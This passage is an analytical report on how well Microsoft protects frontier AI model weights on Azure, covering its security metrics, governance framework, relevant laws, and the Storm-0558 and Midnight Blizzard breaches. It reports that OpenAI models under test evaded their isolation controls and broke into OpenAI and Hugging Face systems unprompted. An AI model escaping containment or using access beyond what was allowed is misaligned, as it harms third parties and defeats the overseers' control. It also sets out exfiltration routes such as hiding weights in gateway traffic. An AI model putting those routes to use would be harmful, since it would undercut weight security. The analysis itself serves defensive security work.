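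Neither improvement limits how many people may open the weights. If 300 engineers have access, the hackers can still bribe or threaten any one of them, however strong the sign-in is. A rule that two people must approve each access would force the hackers to compromise two people instead of one. Microsoft's identity objectives do not include such a rule.

Usually a server reads the weights, with no person involved. When a model server starts, it loads the file using a machine account, so there is no one to tap a security key. The 99.97 percent figure therefore doesn't cover the most common way of reading a model. The initiative has other measures for these accounts. Microsoft is replacing long-lived passwords with system-managed credentials, and by April 2025 it had restricted 4.4 million machine identities to particular network locations. A stolen machine credential should then fail from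 a laptop in another country, but it might still work for someone who had already broken into an allowed part of the network.

The hackers might instead start somewhere nobody watches closely and work inward, which is known as lateral movement. The tenants pillar addresses this. Microsoft had removed 6.3 million tenants by April 2025 and retired another 560,000 by November. It also looks for credentials stored in one environment that would give access to another, such as a password in a test system that works in production. By July 2026 it had reached 98.7 percent isolation between such environments.

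In November 2025 Microsoft reported that its programme to reduce highly privileged applications, one of the less advanced parts of the work, was 78 percent complete. A thief who takes over an application with broad permissions can read whatever the application can. However, Microsoft already required all access to production to come from locked-down devices, which makes malware on an engineer's ordinary laptop much less useful.

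The important boundary for weights is the one around their store. Good separation between a test tenant and production keeps out an intruder who starts in the test tenant. That separation does less against an intruder already in production, where thousands of other services run. Microsoft could give each store of weights its own environment with very few accounts, which its tenant objectives would support, but it has not said whether it does.

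### Getting the file out: networks

By July 2026 Microsoft had revoked public access to more than 732,000 resources, a category that includes databases, storage accounts and virtual machines. This prevents a common accident in which someone leaves a storage account open and a stranger finds it. It is a minimum precaution for a file as valuable as a frontier model.

Microsoft is also placing resources inside network security perimeters, which define what may communicate with what. In November 2025, about 500,000 resources were in enforced mode, in which the perimeter blocks forbidden traffic. Microsoft also counted 1.1 million resources in learning mode, in which engineers mainly observe traffic to learn which rules they need. A perimeter in this mode would not stop hackers. In July, Microsoft described network isolation as "scaling across 1 million resources" but did not say how many were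 in each mode.

In its description of the network pillar, Microsoft tells engineers to "isolate high-value assets and enforce strict egress control" (control of outgoing traffic), which is close to what weights require. Weights are surely a high-value asset, even if Microsoft didn't have them in mind when it wrote the sentence.

But egress control usually limits where data may go, and protecting weights also requires a limit on how much data leaves. A rule might allow a model server to contact only the gateway that passes answers to customers. This would stop the hackers from uploading the file straight to their own computer. They could still send it through the gateway if they controlled the gateway or hid pieces of the file in ordinary answers, because the rule permits that traffic. A cap on total volume would slow them down, but Microsoft doesn't mention one, and it gives no figure for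 egress control.

### Code, alarms and repairs

Anyone who can change the software on a model server can make it send out the weights, so the engineering pillar is relevant to theft. Nearly all changes to production code now require a check that a real person is present. The company's code repositories also enforce a minimum number of approvers, so a corrupt engineer would need a colleague to approve the malicious code.

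The initiative's closest equivalent to two-person approval is a rule that applies to code. An engineer who needs approval to change code might still be able to open the weights file without asking anybody. Microsoft has reduced permanent administrator rights in its engineering systems and requires staff to request temporary ones, but it does not say whether a second person has to approve the request. Extending the approval rule from code to weights seems like a fairly small step for a company that already has the systems to enforce it.

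Attackers could also tamper with one of the many open-source packages that AI systems use, and so get a program running beside the weights. Microsoft's defaults now stop 83 percent of its pipelines, the automated systems that build and release software, from fetching packages from unapproved sources. The other 17 percent is a much larger gap than the one in sign-in. Many of the published objectives also concern production code, and a cluster where researchers train new models might not count as production, although its weights could be the most valuable in the company.

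If hackers get past these defences, Microsoft has to notice them. The number of active detections, automated rules that raise an alarm, rose from more than 250 in November 2025 to more than 350 in July 2026. Some of the earlier additions were designed specifically to detect data being copied out of the company. Microsoft is also moving from rules that detect known attack tools to rules that detect unusual behaviour. This suits weight theft well, because a server that normally sends short answers would be behaving unusually if it suddenly sent gigabytes.

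However, an alarm has to lead to action within hours. Microsoft keeps security logs for at least two years, which would help investigators establish what the group took and how, but only after the group had its copy. In November 2025, only 72 percent of services fully met the company's standard log format, and alarms that rely on that format may work less well on the rest.

The last pillar, response, can do less for stolen weights than for stolen credentials. Microsoft can automatically cancel a stolen token or replace a stolen key, which makes it worthless to the thief, but it cannot cancel a stolen model. The pillar can still help protect weights by repairing weaknesses before anybody uses them. In November 2025, Microsoft dealt with 72 percent of serious cloud vulnerabilities within its shortened deadlines, compared with 73 percent in April. The programme had taken on more kinds of vulnerability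 in the meantime, so the flat figure may hide some improvement, but more than a quarter of the repairs still missed the target.

Compared with RAND's scale, the pillars are strongest on general security and weakest on controls specific to weights. Microsoft's best figure is for multifactor authentication, which RAND introduces at SL1. The published objectives don't include software that makes weights hard to copy, which RAND adds at SL3, or hardware limits on outgoing data, which it adds at SL4. Microsoft may have both controls, but the initiative's progress figures don't show whether it does.

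### AI that searches for weaknesses

The initiative uses AI most directly to find flaws before attackers do. Microsoft's main tool for this is MDASH ("multi-model agentic scanning harness"), which it built to search source code. Help Net Security's *Microsoft responds to security challenges facing code, AI agents, and models* reports that MDASH uses more than 100 specialised AI agents, which draw on several models. The agents look for possible vulnerabilities and check whether each one is real and exploitable.

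Microsoft's MDASH system helped researchers find 16 previously unknown vulnerabilities in the parts of Windows that handle networking and authentication, according to Campus Technology's *Microsoft Intros New Agentic AI Security Multi-Model Defense System* (2026). Four were critical remote code execution flaws, which let an attacker run programs on someone else's machine from a distance. Microsoft has since begun using MDASH routinely on Windows, Azure and its identity systems. The last two matter for weights because Azure separates customers' models from one another and the identity systems control who can open them.

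A second system combines MDASH's results with other information. It examines a cloud service's source code, account settings, network layout and behaviour while running, and looks for weaknesses that are dangerous only in combination. Microsoft uses it to check live services against the initiative's requirements. A theft of weights would probably need such a combination, for example a minor bug in one service, an account with slightly too many permissions and a network path left open by mistake. A reviewer who looked at only one of these might reasonably let it pass.

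Microsoft's engineers confirmed more than 90 percent of this second system's findings, an impressive rate that means they waste little time on false alarms. But the rate doesn't measure how many weaknesses the system missed. A scanner that reported ten real flaws and overlooked a hundred others would have a perfect score. MDASH also cannot do much about an employee who deliberately misuses legitimate access.

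In July 2026 Microsoft introduced its own security model, MAI-Cyber-1-Flash, trained on the company's records of exploits and repairs. SiliconANGLE's *Microsoft’s introduces its first agent-powered cybersecurity model* (2026) reports that this model handled about 90 percent of the work inside MDASH, while OpenAI's GPT-5.4 handled the hardest 10 percent. Microsoft now has to guard the new model's weights too, because someone who stole them might be able to extract some of what the model had learned about weaknesses in Microsoft's own software.

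### How much is 99.97 percent?

The figures from successive reports show steady improvement, though Microsoft has not always counted the same thing.

| Measure | April 2025 | November 2025 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phishing-resistant sign-in | 92% of employees' productivity accounts | 99.6% of users and devices | 99.97% of user and device pairs |
| Isolation of credentials across boundaries | About 94% | About 98% | 98.7% |
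| Objectives at target | None reported | None reported | 3 |
| Objectives nearly complete | 5 | 5 | 3 |
| Objectives with significant progress | 11 | 12 | 12 |

The sign-in and credential percentages moved by similar amounts, but at levels this high the remainder is more informative. If the last two sign-in figures are comparable, the unprotected share fell from 0.4 percent to 0.03 percent, a factor of about 13. The remainder for credentials fell from about 2 percent to 1.3 percent, or by roughly a third.

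In a large company, even a tiny unprotected share can leave a fair number of openings. Out of every 100,000 user and device pairs, 30 lack the protection. Microsoft does not say how many credentials make up the 1.3 percent, or whether any of them belong to systems that handle weights. It also gives no total to compare with the 732,000 closed resources, so the number still open to the public is unknown. Some have to stay open because customers need to reach them.

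A calculation with invented numbers shows why the remaining gaps matter so much. Suppose 200 gaps are left, and each has an independent 1 percent chance of offering a way to the weights. The chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 87 percent. If Microsoft closes half of the gaps, the chance falls only to 63 percent. Microsoft has to get down to 10 gaps before it drops to about 10 percent. The same pattern holds for any attacker patient enough to try every gap.

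The calculation is unfair to Microsoft in one respect, because it assumes that a single gap is enough. The group in the example would need to sign in, reach the right environment, get permission to read the file, and then get it out. If the defence at each step failed 1 percent of the time, independently of the others, all four would fail together once in 100 million attempts. On this view, high percentages across several pillars give very good protection, and the initiative's breadth is its best feature.

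In practice, security gaps are unlikely to be independent. The last few accounts without strong sign-in are often on old or unusual systems that engineers have found difficult to change, and those systems also tend to have poor logging and forgotten network connections. Microsoft itself warns that determined attackers can chain together weak accounts, neglected equipment and mismatched settings when they occur in the same place. A state that wants one particular file can spend months looking for such a place, while a criminal who sends the same phishing message to everyone will rarely find one.

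How reassuring the 99.97 percent figure is thus depends on which accounts and devices make up the other 0.03 percent. Meeting-room devices and a few forgotten test accounts would hardly make the weights less safe. A single account on the team that runs GPT-6.2 Astra would be a serious problem, but the published figure would be the same.

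## What have Microsoft, the law and the model owners promised about protecting weights?

Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework*, last revised in February 2026, bases the security of a model's weights on how dangerous the model is. For models with the second-highest danger rating, Microsoft promises protection against most criminals and insiders. It does not promise to protect models of any rating against states. Microsoft's progress figures for the Secure Future Initiative, a separate effort, don't show which attackers it expects to keep away from a frontier model.

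The policy grew out of voluntary commitments that Microsoft and 15 other AI developers made in May 2024. Since then the EU, California and New York have written similar duties into law, and OpenAI and Anthropic have policies of their own. Most of these promises suit a company that both trains a model and controls the machines it runs on, but on Azure the model's owner and the custodian of its weights are often different companies.

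### From danger rating to security

Microsoft first screens models with a leading indicator assessment. Staff run benchmarks of general abilities, such as scientific reasoning and software engineering, at several points between the start of training and release, and at least every six months. If a model shows frontier capabilities, they assess it more deeply and rate it low, medium, high or critical in three areas: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, help with cyberattacks, and the ability to do expert-level work by itself. In 2026 Microsoft added loss of human control and harmful manipulation to the list, but it has not yet set thresholds for either.

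A model counts as high-risk for cyberattacks if it gives attackers of low to medium skill meaningful help with highly disruptive attacks, for example by discovering new chains of zero-days. It counts as critical if it gives a low-skilled person meaningful help in finding and exploiting major vulnerabilities, or if it lets well-resourced experts carry out new and effective attacks on hardened targets.

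The level of security depends on the rating a model gets before Microsoft adds safeguards such as trained refusals. This is right, because a thief can remove those safeguards. Testers must also try to bring out the model's full abilities, including by fine-tuning it, as a thief with the weights could. Otherwise, a dangerous model that refused every test question might get weak protection.

### What each rating promises

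| Rating | Microsoft's promise | Nearest RAND level |
|---|---|---|
| Low or medium | "Robust baseline security protection" | Unclear, since Microsoft names no attackers or controls |
| High | Measures "protective against most cybercrime groups and insider threats" | Roughly SL3 |
| Critical | "The highest level of security safeguards," still to be worked out | Unclear; one likely measure belongs to SL4 |

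Microsoft encrypts the weights of high-risk models and protects them with several layers of defence, in case one fails. It restricts access to the weights of its most capable models to core research, safety and security teams. It also has testers simulate attempts to steal the weights, and brings in outside firms for this where it thinks that appropriate.

These measures come close to RAND's SL3, but Microsoft's wording is a little weaker. Microsoft promises to stop only "most" cybercrime groups and does not mention the industrial spies that SL3 covers. Its list of measures also omits SL3's copy-resistant access software, though Microsoft presents the list as examples and may well do more. Microsoft does not mention state hacking groups either. Its promise covers most insiders, which could easily leave out those with the most support, such as an employee recruited by a foreign intelligence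 service.

Encryption and the access rule would also be hard to apply to a model on sale, which runs in dozens of data centres instead of a laboratory. Microsoft does not explain how it protects weights once a server has decrypted them to answer questions. The access rule does not clearly allow for the engineers who keep a service running, because they are neither researchers nor safety staff.

Microsoft writes that "further work and investment are needed" before security practices can protect critical models. It says the requirements "will likely include" hardened workstations that resist tampering and keep detailed logs, along with physical limits on bandwidth between the weights and the outside world. The bandwidth limits correspond to RAND's SL4 and would protect against a state attacker better than anything else in the framework. But this list of requirements is only a forecast, and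 Microsoft gives no date for it. The framework does not mention the completely isolated storage that RAND requires at SL5.

Microsoft promises in the framework that if it finds a risk it cannot sufficiently mitigate, it will pause development and deployment until it can. This could make up for unfinished security because, read strictly, it would stop Microsoft from deploying a critical-risk model whose weights it could not protect. Microsoft's own executives make the decision, weighing a model's benefits against the remaining risk. Internal auditors and the board oversee the process, but nobody outside the company has to agree that the weights are safe enough.

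### What changed after the first year

Microsoft published the first version of its *Frontier Governance Framework* in February 2025. Its security requirements for high and critical models are almost word for word the same as those in the 2026 version. The 2026 version's main addition on weights is a sentence adopting RAND's security levels "as a benchmark to guide robustness requirements" for unreleased weights and critical infrastructure. Microsoft does not say which level it is aiming for, and using the levels as a benchmark does not commit it to reaching any of them.

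"Unreleased" is also ambiguous. It might cover all weights that the public cannot download, including those of nearly every commercial model. Or it might cover only the weights of models not yet on sale, in which case the benchmark would stop applying just as Microsoft began copying the weights to more data centres.

Both versions say that models with critical risk "may emerge in the future." By September 2026, OpenAI had rated one of its models critical on its own scale, which is separate from Microsoft's. InfoQ's *GPT-6 Astra Is the First Model OpenAI Classifies as Critical for Cybersecurity* (2026) reports that in expert-led tests the model found previously unknown vulnerabilities in a browser and in the core of an operating system, then built working exploits for them. Those abilities sound much like Microsoft's critical threshold, which includes new and effective attacks on hardened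 targets. Microsoft now sells GPT-6.2 Astra, a later model in the same line, on Azure. It therefore probably holds weights that would rate critical on its own scale, and it has not published finished security requirements for that rating.

Microsoft loosened some other commitments. In 2025 it promised to repeat the deeper assessment of a model at least every six months, but now it promises to do so when the model's risk profile changes materially. It used to discuss improvements to the framework every six months and now does so at least once a year. But it has also promised to publish any material revision within 30 days and added a round of screening after the last stage of training.

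Microsoft says in its *Responsible AI Transparency Report* (2026) that the changes "do not reflect shifts in operational policy." That may be true of its staff's daily work, but it's hard to reconcile with the text, which now requires them to do some things less often. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, which graded Microsoft's 2025 version along with other developers' frameworks, found that some commitments in the industry appeared to have weakened without clear justification. The median developer scored 21 percent on how it proposed to treat risks. A framework that combined the best commitment from any company on each criterion would have scored only 54 percent.

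### Which models does the framework cover?

In 2025 Microsoft promised to screen any model that its teams were optimising for frontier capabilities, or that it otherwise expected to have them. It also promised to screen any model whose main training run took more than 10²⁶ FLOPs. (A FLOP is a single arithmetic operation, and developers count them to measure how much computation a training run takes.)

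The 2026 version replaces these tests with a legal one. Microsoft now screens models that fall under the frontier requirements of laws such as the EU's AI Act, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act. The EU's threshold is 10²⁵ FLOPs, a tenth of Microsoft's old one, so the change brings in more large models. But it also removes the test that relied on Microsoft's judgement of what a model could do. A small, specialised model can be dangerous in one field while falling far below any compute threshold, and Microsoft could previously have screened it under that test. Microsoft can still choose to screen such a model, but the framework no longer requires it to.

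Under a separate rule in the framework, Microsoft screens a model trained by another company if Microsoft fine-tunes it with more than a third of the computation used to train the original. If Microsoft does not know the original figure, the threshold is a third of 10²⁵ FLOPs, or about 3.3 × 10²⁴.

Adapting an OpenAI model for Copilot or for a customer would normally take far less computation than that. To bring the model under the rule, Microsoft would have to fine-tune it with nearly half the computation it used to build the base model of its own flagship, MAI-Thinking-1, from scratch. According to Microsoft AI, MAI-Thinking-1 has 34.7 billion active weights and was trained on 33.55 trillion tokens before reinforcement learning, the later stage in which a model learns from feedback on its answers. Training computation is commonly estimated at six operations per active weight per token,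 which gives about 7 × 10²⁴ FLOPs for the base model.

The framework is more naturally read as excluding OpenAI models that Microsoft merely hosts, and even more clearly excluding Claude. It has a separate rule for heavily fine-tuned third-party models, which would be pointless if it already covered all large third-party models. Microsoft also describes the framework as assessing "Microsoft's most advanced AI models," and in two places as governing "first party frontier model development." Taken literally, though, the legal test could include a hosted OpenAI model, since frontier laws surely apply to GPT-6.2 Astra.

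*Pathways to AGI* (2026) goes further and argues that none of the internal governance Microsoft applies to its Copilot assistant covers the frontier models it offers through Azure, because OpenAI evaluates those. This is too strong, since Microsoft applies its broader AI governance programme to everything it deploys and ran its own tests of GPT-6.2 Astra before selling it. But the criticism holds for the security tiers, because nothing in the framework clearly obliges Microsoft to encrypt OpenAI's weights, restrict who can open them or hire testers to try to steal them.

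Microsoft may do all of this anyway. The Secure Future Initiative covers the servers, OpenAI has strong reasons to demand good protection in its contracts, and it would be odd for Microsoft to guard its own weaker models more carefully than its partner's. These are reasons to expect good security, but outsiders have no published standard to hold Microsoft to, and the framework is weakest for the most valuable weights on Azure.

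### Has Microsoft rated any of its own models?

Microsoft promises in the framework to publish a model's risk classification, leaving out details that would be dangerous or commercially sensitive. It appears not to have published a classification for any MAI model. Neither Microsoft AI's *MAI-thinking-1 model card* nor the model's entry in the Azure catalogue gives one. In the technical report, Microsoft AI calls structured evaluations of dangerous capabilities "out of scope for this release."

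Microsoft did test the model in other ways. Its red teamers tried more than 2,170 scenarios across 25 categories of forbidden content, each over several turns of conversation, and Microsoft's central red team and outside vendors ran further attacks. Their findings led to improvements, including a fall of about 44 percent in successful jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's refusals. But these tests measure whether a customer can talk the model into a harmful answer, not how much harm the model could do once a thief had trained the refusals out of it. That potential harm should determine how well Microsoft guards the weights.

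The rating may be missing because the framework did not require one. MAI-Thinking-1 used 7 × 10²⁴ FLOPs before reinforcement learning, which is 70 percent of the EU's threshold and 7 percent of California's. If reinforcement learning added less than 3 × 10²⁴, the model falls below both thresholds, and the 2026 framework does not require Microsoft to screen it. The 2025 version might not have required screening either, because Microsoft defined frontier capabilities there as a significant jump beyond the best existing models, and it admits that MAI-Thinking-1 "does not lead the field."

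Microsoft may also have run the missing tests after the technical report appeared in June 2026, since it did not open MAI-Thinking-1 to a wider public preview until August. The company lists misuse for cyberattacks among the main risks it examined. It also works with eight firms and government institutes that specialise in severe dangers such as biological, chemical and cyber weapons. If any of them assessed the model, Microsoft has not published a resulting rating.

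The case of MAI Cyber 2 Flash is harder to excuse. In Microsoft AI's benchmark comparison, it beat GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI considers a critical cyber risk. Microsoft should publicly rate a model that can compete with GPT-6 Astra in this field, even though one benchmark does not show that the two are equally dangerous, especially since OpenAI's rating rests on expert tests that went as far as working exploits. If training MAI Cyber 2 Flash took too little computation to reach a legal threshold, the framework does not require a rating. In that case, anyone judging whether the weights are safe enough has to guess which tier applies.

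According to the technical report, Microsoft trained MAI-Thinking-1's base model at a single site, on about 8,000 NVIDIA chips in a cluster it operates within Azure. Microsoft was therefore the model's owner, developer and custodian, and had full control over the cluster's security. The framework fits cases like this well.

### What the law requires

Three laws deal with the security of frontier models, and all of them put the duty on the developer.

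| Law | Who has the duty | What it requires for weights | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, with its Code of Practice | Providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk," presumed above 10²⁵ FLOPs | Adequate cybersecurity for the model and its physical infrastructure | Duties began in August 2025; the European Commission gained its enforcement powers in August 2026 |
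| California's SB 53 | Developers with a model above 10²⁶ FLOPs and annual revenue above $500 million | A public framework that covers how the developer secures unreleased weights | In force since January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | Much the same developers as in California | Much the same as in California | Signed in December 2025, due to take effect on January 1, 2027 |

The EU's rules are the most detailed. The AI Act itself requires only "adequate" protection, but developers can show compliance by following the Code of Practice, a voluntary rulebook from July 2025 that Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic have signed. Signatories must state which attackers their security is meant to stop, including at least insiders and outsiders who do not work for a state. They must also consider other attackers they expect, which for a leading model should include states, but the code does not make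 protection against states part of the minimum. It also calls for encrypted weights and a register of every device and location that stores them.

The code exempts a model from its security commitment if anyone can download a more capable one. The exemption might apply to MAI-Thinking-1, given its modest results on independent benchmarks, but not to GPT-6.2 Astra or the strongest Claude models.

California law lets developers set their own security standard. A company must publish a framework describing how it protects unreleased weights from unauthorised transfer by people inside or outside the company, and it risks a fine of up to $1 million per violation if it doesn't follow that framework. The threat of fines makes written promises more binding, but it also encourages companies to promise little, because a framework that commits to stopping "most cybercrime groups" is easier to comply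 with than one that commits to stopping China. These duties apply to Microsoft only if it has trained a model with more than 10²⁶ FLOPs, and MAI-Thinking-1 probably used far less.

The rules on reporting also differ. Under the EU's code, signatories must tell the authorities about a serious security breach, including the theft of weights, within days. In California, stolen weights count as a "critical safety incident" only if the theft leads to death or injury, so the law might never require a report if a state quietly copied a model and used it for espionage. New York's law sets a 72-hour deadline for reporting an incident, compared with 15 days in California.

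None of the three laws gives a clear duty to a company that only hosts someone else's weights. OpenAI is the developer of GPT-6.2 Astra. The EU's wording affects the host indirectly, because OpenAI has to secure the model's "physical infrastructure," much of which belongs to Microsoft. OpenAI can meet this duty only by demanding the right protection in its contract and checking that Microsoft provides it. It has to do the same for the register of locations, which it can hardly keep without knowing where Microsoft puts the copies. If Microsoft lost the weights, the regulator would contact OpenAI first.

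OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* proposes that governments require both developers and "inference providers," the services that host and run AI models, to secure the systems they control. Microsoft is one of the largest inference providers, so the proposal would give it a direct legal duty to secure weights that it holds but does not own.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic promise

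OpenAI's main policy, the Preparedness Framework, links security to danger ratings much as Microsoft's policy does. OpenAI also has a second policy, the Frontier Governance Framework, which has the same name as Microsoft's (Samadi, 2026, *From Risk Framework to Public Claim*). Rework, a software vendor's blog and thus a weak source, dates OpenAI's version to May 2026 and lists security risk management among its subjects.

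The critical rating tested these policies. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published on August 18, 2026, announced stronger security and monitoring after early evidence that Astra might reach the critical threshold. Much of that work concerned OpenAI's own research environments. OpenAI released the model in September. It has not made clear how far its stricter controls extend to the copies that Microsoft runs on Azure, where OpenAI's staff do not manage the hardware.

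Another reason for the new measures was an incident in which OpenAI's own models were the attackers. During internal tests of their hacking abilities, the models got around the controls meant to isolate them, then broke into parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure and the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. According to OpenAI, nobody had instructed them to target Hugging Face. A custodian also has to consider attacks by the models it hosts, since they already run inside its outer defences. Microsoft's promise to stop most "insider threats" was probably about people, though it could be read to include such models.

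Anthropic treats its own models as a possible threat to weights. Its August *Risk Report* (2026) lists weight security among the measures that can block a misaligned model, meaning one that pursues goals its developer did not intend. Anthropic's current safeguards are not meant to stop sophisticated human insiders.

If "insiders" includes cloud companies' staff, Anthropic has in effect conceded that a capable and determined Microsoft employee might be able to take Claude's weights. If it includes only Anthropic's own staff, cloud employees must belong to another category, and it matters a great deal which one.

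### Could the host be the thief?

Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, raised this problem there in late 2025. He argued that Anthropic was probably breaking its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out its safety and security commitments. At the time, Anthropic promised to be highly protected against attackers including corporate espionage teams.

Habryka argued that weights are never safer than the machines that hold them. Anthropic runs Claude in other companies' data centres, including Google's and Amazon's, and it had just announced its partnership with Microsoft. These companies also compete with Anthropic. If a senior executive at one of them decided to steal Claude, a team from that company could get physical access to the servers for as long as it needed. Habryka thought a competent team could then extract the weights without great difficulty. Such a team would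 be a corporate espionage team, so he concluded that Anthropic was not protected against a kind of attacker it had promised to stop.

Jason Clinton, Anthropic's chief information security officer, replied on the forum that the company applied the same security standard to every environment where it deployed its models and had made no exceptions for clouds. He would not discuss particular partnerships. He answered the charge that Anthropic ignored the clouds, but he did not explain what would stop a cloud provider's own team from physically tampering with the hardware with management's support.

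Much of the dispute depends on definitions. Anthropic's policy already excluded sophisticated insiders, and one can argue that people who legitimately work on the machines are insiders, whoever employs them, so Anthropic kept its promise. Habryka's reading seems closer to what an ordinary reader would take "corporate espionage teams" to mean, since the phrase makes no exception for Anthropic's business partners. But if Anthropic is right about the wording, the physical risk is still the same, and Anthropic never promised to address it.

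Microsoft's leadership seems very unlikely to order the theft of a customer's model. A cloud company's business depends on customers trusting it with their secrets, and if it were caught stealing one customer's model, it could lose many of the others. It would also need everyone involved to stay silent, and it could not openly sell what it had stolen. Microsoft has even less reason to steal from OpenAI, because its licence already lets it use OpenAI's models.

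The argument is more worrying if a state takes the executive's place. An intelligence service needs only one or a few people with access to the right machines, whom it can bribe, threaten or place there, rather than the support of Microsoft's management. These insiders would have less time than Habryka's team and would have to hide from their own employer, which makes the job considerably harder. But they would not care about Microsoft's reputation, which is the company's strongest reason to behave well.

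Habryka's argument also applies to Microsoft more now than when he made it, because some Claude models have since started running on Azure hardware, which Microsoft's technicians can access.

Anthropic has since replaced the policy that Habryka criticised. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) praises the company for committing to third-party audits, but urges it to reverse the "walk-back on pause commitments" in version 3.0 of the policy. This matters for security because, without a promise to pause, a company that finds it cannot secure its weights on someone else's machines can disclose the problem and carry on.

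## Could the two state breaches have reached model weights?

Probably neither breach reached any model weights. Both groups were after email, and Microsoft has never reported evidence that either one reached a model. But each group obtained something that it would also need to steal weights, and gaps in the investigations make it hard to rule out that they went further. Microsoft also had weights to steal, since it was already offering OpenAI's GPT-4 through Azure when the first breach came to light in June 2023.

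### Storm-0558

In May and June 2023, a hacking group that Microsoft calls Storm-0558 broke into the email of 22 organisations and 503 related personal accounts. The fullest public report on the breach is the *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024) by the Cyber Safety Review Board, a US panel of government officials and private experts. It describes the group as affiliated with China and engaged in espionage. The victims included Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo and Nicholas Burns, the US ambassador to China. The group downloaded about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone.

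The group did this without anyone's password, because it had a signing key that Microsoft had created in 2016 for consumer accounts. The key let it forge validly signed tokens in other people's names.

Microsoft had planned to retire this key in March 2021 but delayed doing so. It replaced its consumer keys by hand until 2021, when it stopped after a major cloud outage linked to that process. It had no automatic alert to tell staff how old the active keys were.

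Microsoft's *Results of Major Technical Investigations for Storm-0558 Key Acquisition* (2023) explains why the consumer key, which should have opened only consumer mail, also opened business mail. In September 2018 Microsoft began publishing its consumer and business keys in one place. Services that used the combined list had to check both that a token's signature was valid and that the key was of the right kind, but Microsoft's software library checked only the signature. When developers moved the business mail system to the combined list in 2022, they assumed the library checked both. With the key and this flaw, the group could open essentially any account in Exchange Online, Microsoft's cloud mail service.

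The State Department was the first to notice the intrusion, through a rule its analysts had written to detect unusual access to mailboxes, nicknamed "Big Yellow Taxi." The rule raised alerts in mid-June, and the department contacted Microsoft on June 16. It relied on a detailed log that Microsoft sold only with a premium licence, which few if any of the other victims had. Microsoft at first suspected stolen passwords or infected devices, and needed ten days to work out that the intruders were forging tokens. The group had access to some mailboxes for at least six weeks.

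Microsoft has not established how the group got the key. In a September 2023 post, it said the key had most probably leaked in a crash dump, a snapshot of a program's memory saved when the program fails. According to the post, staff moved the snapshot from the isolated production network to the corporate network, where the group found it using an engineer's stolen account. Microsoft soon realised that it had never found a crash dump containing the key, but it corrected the post only in March 2024, after repeated questions from the Board. Its leading hypothesis was still some operational error of this kind. Its investigators had drawn up 46 hypotheses, including a malicious insider and a quantum computer that could break the encryption.

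Storm-0558 did use an engineer's stolen account, and was in Microsoft's corporate network with it between April and August 2021. The engineer had joined when Microsoft bought Affirmed Networks. According to the Board, the group was looking for documents about identity and how Microsoft manages Azure services. The Board also considered it unresolved whether the group had taken other keys. This earlier intrusion may matter more for the security of weights than the stolen mail, because the group studied how Azure works and nobody can list everything it took.

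### Midnight Blizzard

Five months after Microsoft shut out Storm-0558, a Russian group got into the company's systems by guessing a password. Microsoft calls the group Midnight Blizzard, and the US and British governments identify it as Russia's foreign intelligence service, the SVR.

The group used a password spray, in which an attacker tries a few common passwords on many accounts. Microsoft (2024) explains that the hackers avoided attention by limiting the number of accounts they targeted, making few attempts and sending their traffic through home internet connections. One guess worked, on an account in an old test tenant without multifactor authentication, so one of the world's most capable intelligence services did not need its more advanced techniques to get in. RAND introduces multifactor authentication at SL1, the level meant to stop amateurs.

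The hackers used the test account to reach an old test application that still had elevated access to Microsoft's corporate environment. They created more applications and a new user account to approve them there. They then used the old application to give the new ones a role that allowed access to mailboxes.

The Midnight Blizzard hackers read the mail of senior executives and of employees in cybersecurity, legal and other teams. At first they were looking for what Microsoft knew about their group. Microsoft's security team discovered them on January 12, 2024, and cut off their access to the mail accounts on about January 13, according to Microsoft's *Form 8-K* (2024), a notice to the US financial regulator. By then they had been inside Microsoft's systems for six or seven weeks.

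Microsoft (2024) announced on January 19 that it had no evidence that the attackers had access to "customer environments, production systems, source code, or AI systems." This seems to be the company's only public statement about AI systems related to either breach.

Seven weeks later, on March 8, Microsoft (2024) reported that the hackers had reached some of its source code repositories and internal systems, so the earlier statement about source code no longer held. The hackers were using information from the stolen mail to break into other systems. The mail contained various secrets, including some that customers and Microsoft had sent each other. In February, the hackers had also increased some kinds of attack, such as password sprays, as much as tenfold.

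In its March statement, Microsoft said it had still found no evidence that the hackers had compromised the systems its customers use, but it did not mention AI systems. It may have had nothing new to report about them. The January statement may also have been correct when Microsoft made it, since the hackers seem to have reached the source code later. But outsiders cannot tell whether Microsoft checked its AI systems again after learning that the hackers had got beyond email.

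Microsoft has not declared the matter closed either. It warned in a March 2024 filing that "further unauthorized access may occur." Its July 2026 annual report still lists the possibility that the group will use what it took to attempt new break-ins (Microsoft, 2026).

### What a thief of weights would have needed

Either group would have needed five things to copy a model from Azure: an identity that the systems trust, permission to read the storage holding the weights, the decryption key, a way to move terabytes out, and enough time before anyone noticed. In the table, "lacked" means that nobody has reported evidence that the group had it.

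| Requirement | Storm-0558 | Midnight Blizzard |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted identity | Had for mail; may have had for other services | Had in the corporate environment; lacked in production |
| Permission to read the store | May have had, if the store accepted forged tokens | May have had in the corporate environment; lacked in production |
| Decryption key | Lacked, but may not have needed to steal one separately | Lacked, but may not have needed to steal one separately |
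| Way to move terabytes out | Lacked | Lacked |
| Time before detection | Had at least six weeks | Had six or seven weeks |

Storm-0558 could impersonate almost any user of Microsoft's mail, and its key probably worked on other services too. *Storm-0558 Update*, by the security company Wiz, explains that the group could have impersonated consumers in any application that accepted consumer accounts, and business users in any application with the same flaw as the mail system. SecurityWeek reported that Wiz's list of affected services included SharePoint, Teams and OneDrive. The Board agreed that the key could have given access to other Microsoft cloud applications, although Microsoft was confident that the group had used it only for mail.

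Whether the key would have worked on a store of weights depends on how strictly that store checked tokens. Microsoft used various software libraries to check them, so one service might have accepted a forged token that another rejected. Microsoft has not said which libraries protected OpenAI's models.

A forged token carries the permissions of the person it names, so Storm-0558 would have had to find out who could read the weights and then forge a token in that person's name. Even this might have failed, because Microsoft's staff use separate accounts for production and get access to systems there only when they need it for an approved task. Without such a task, a token forged in an engineer's name might not have given access to anything.

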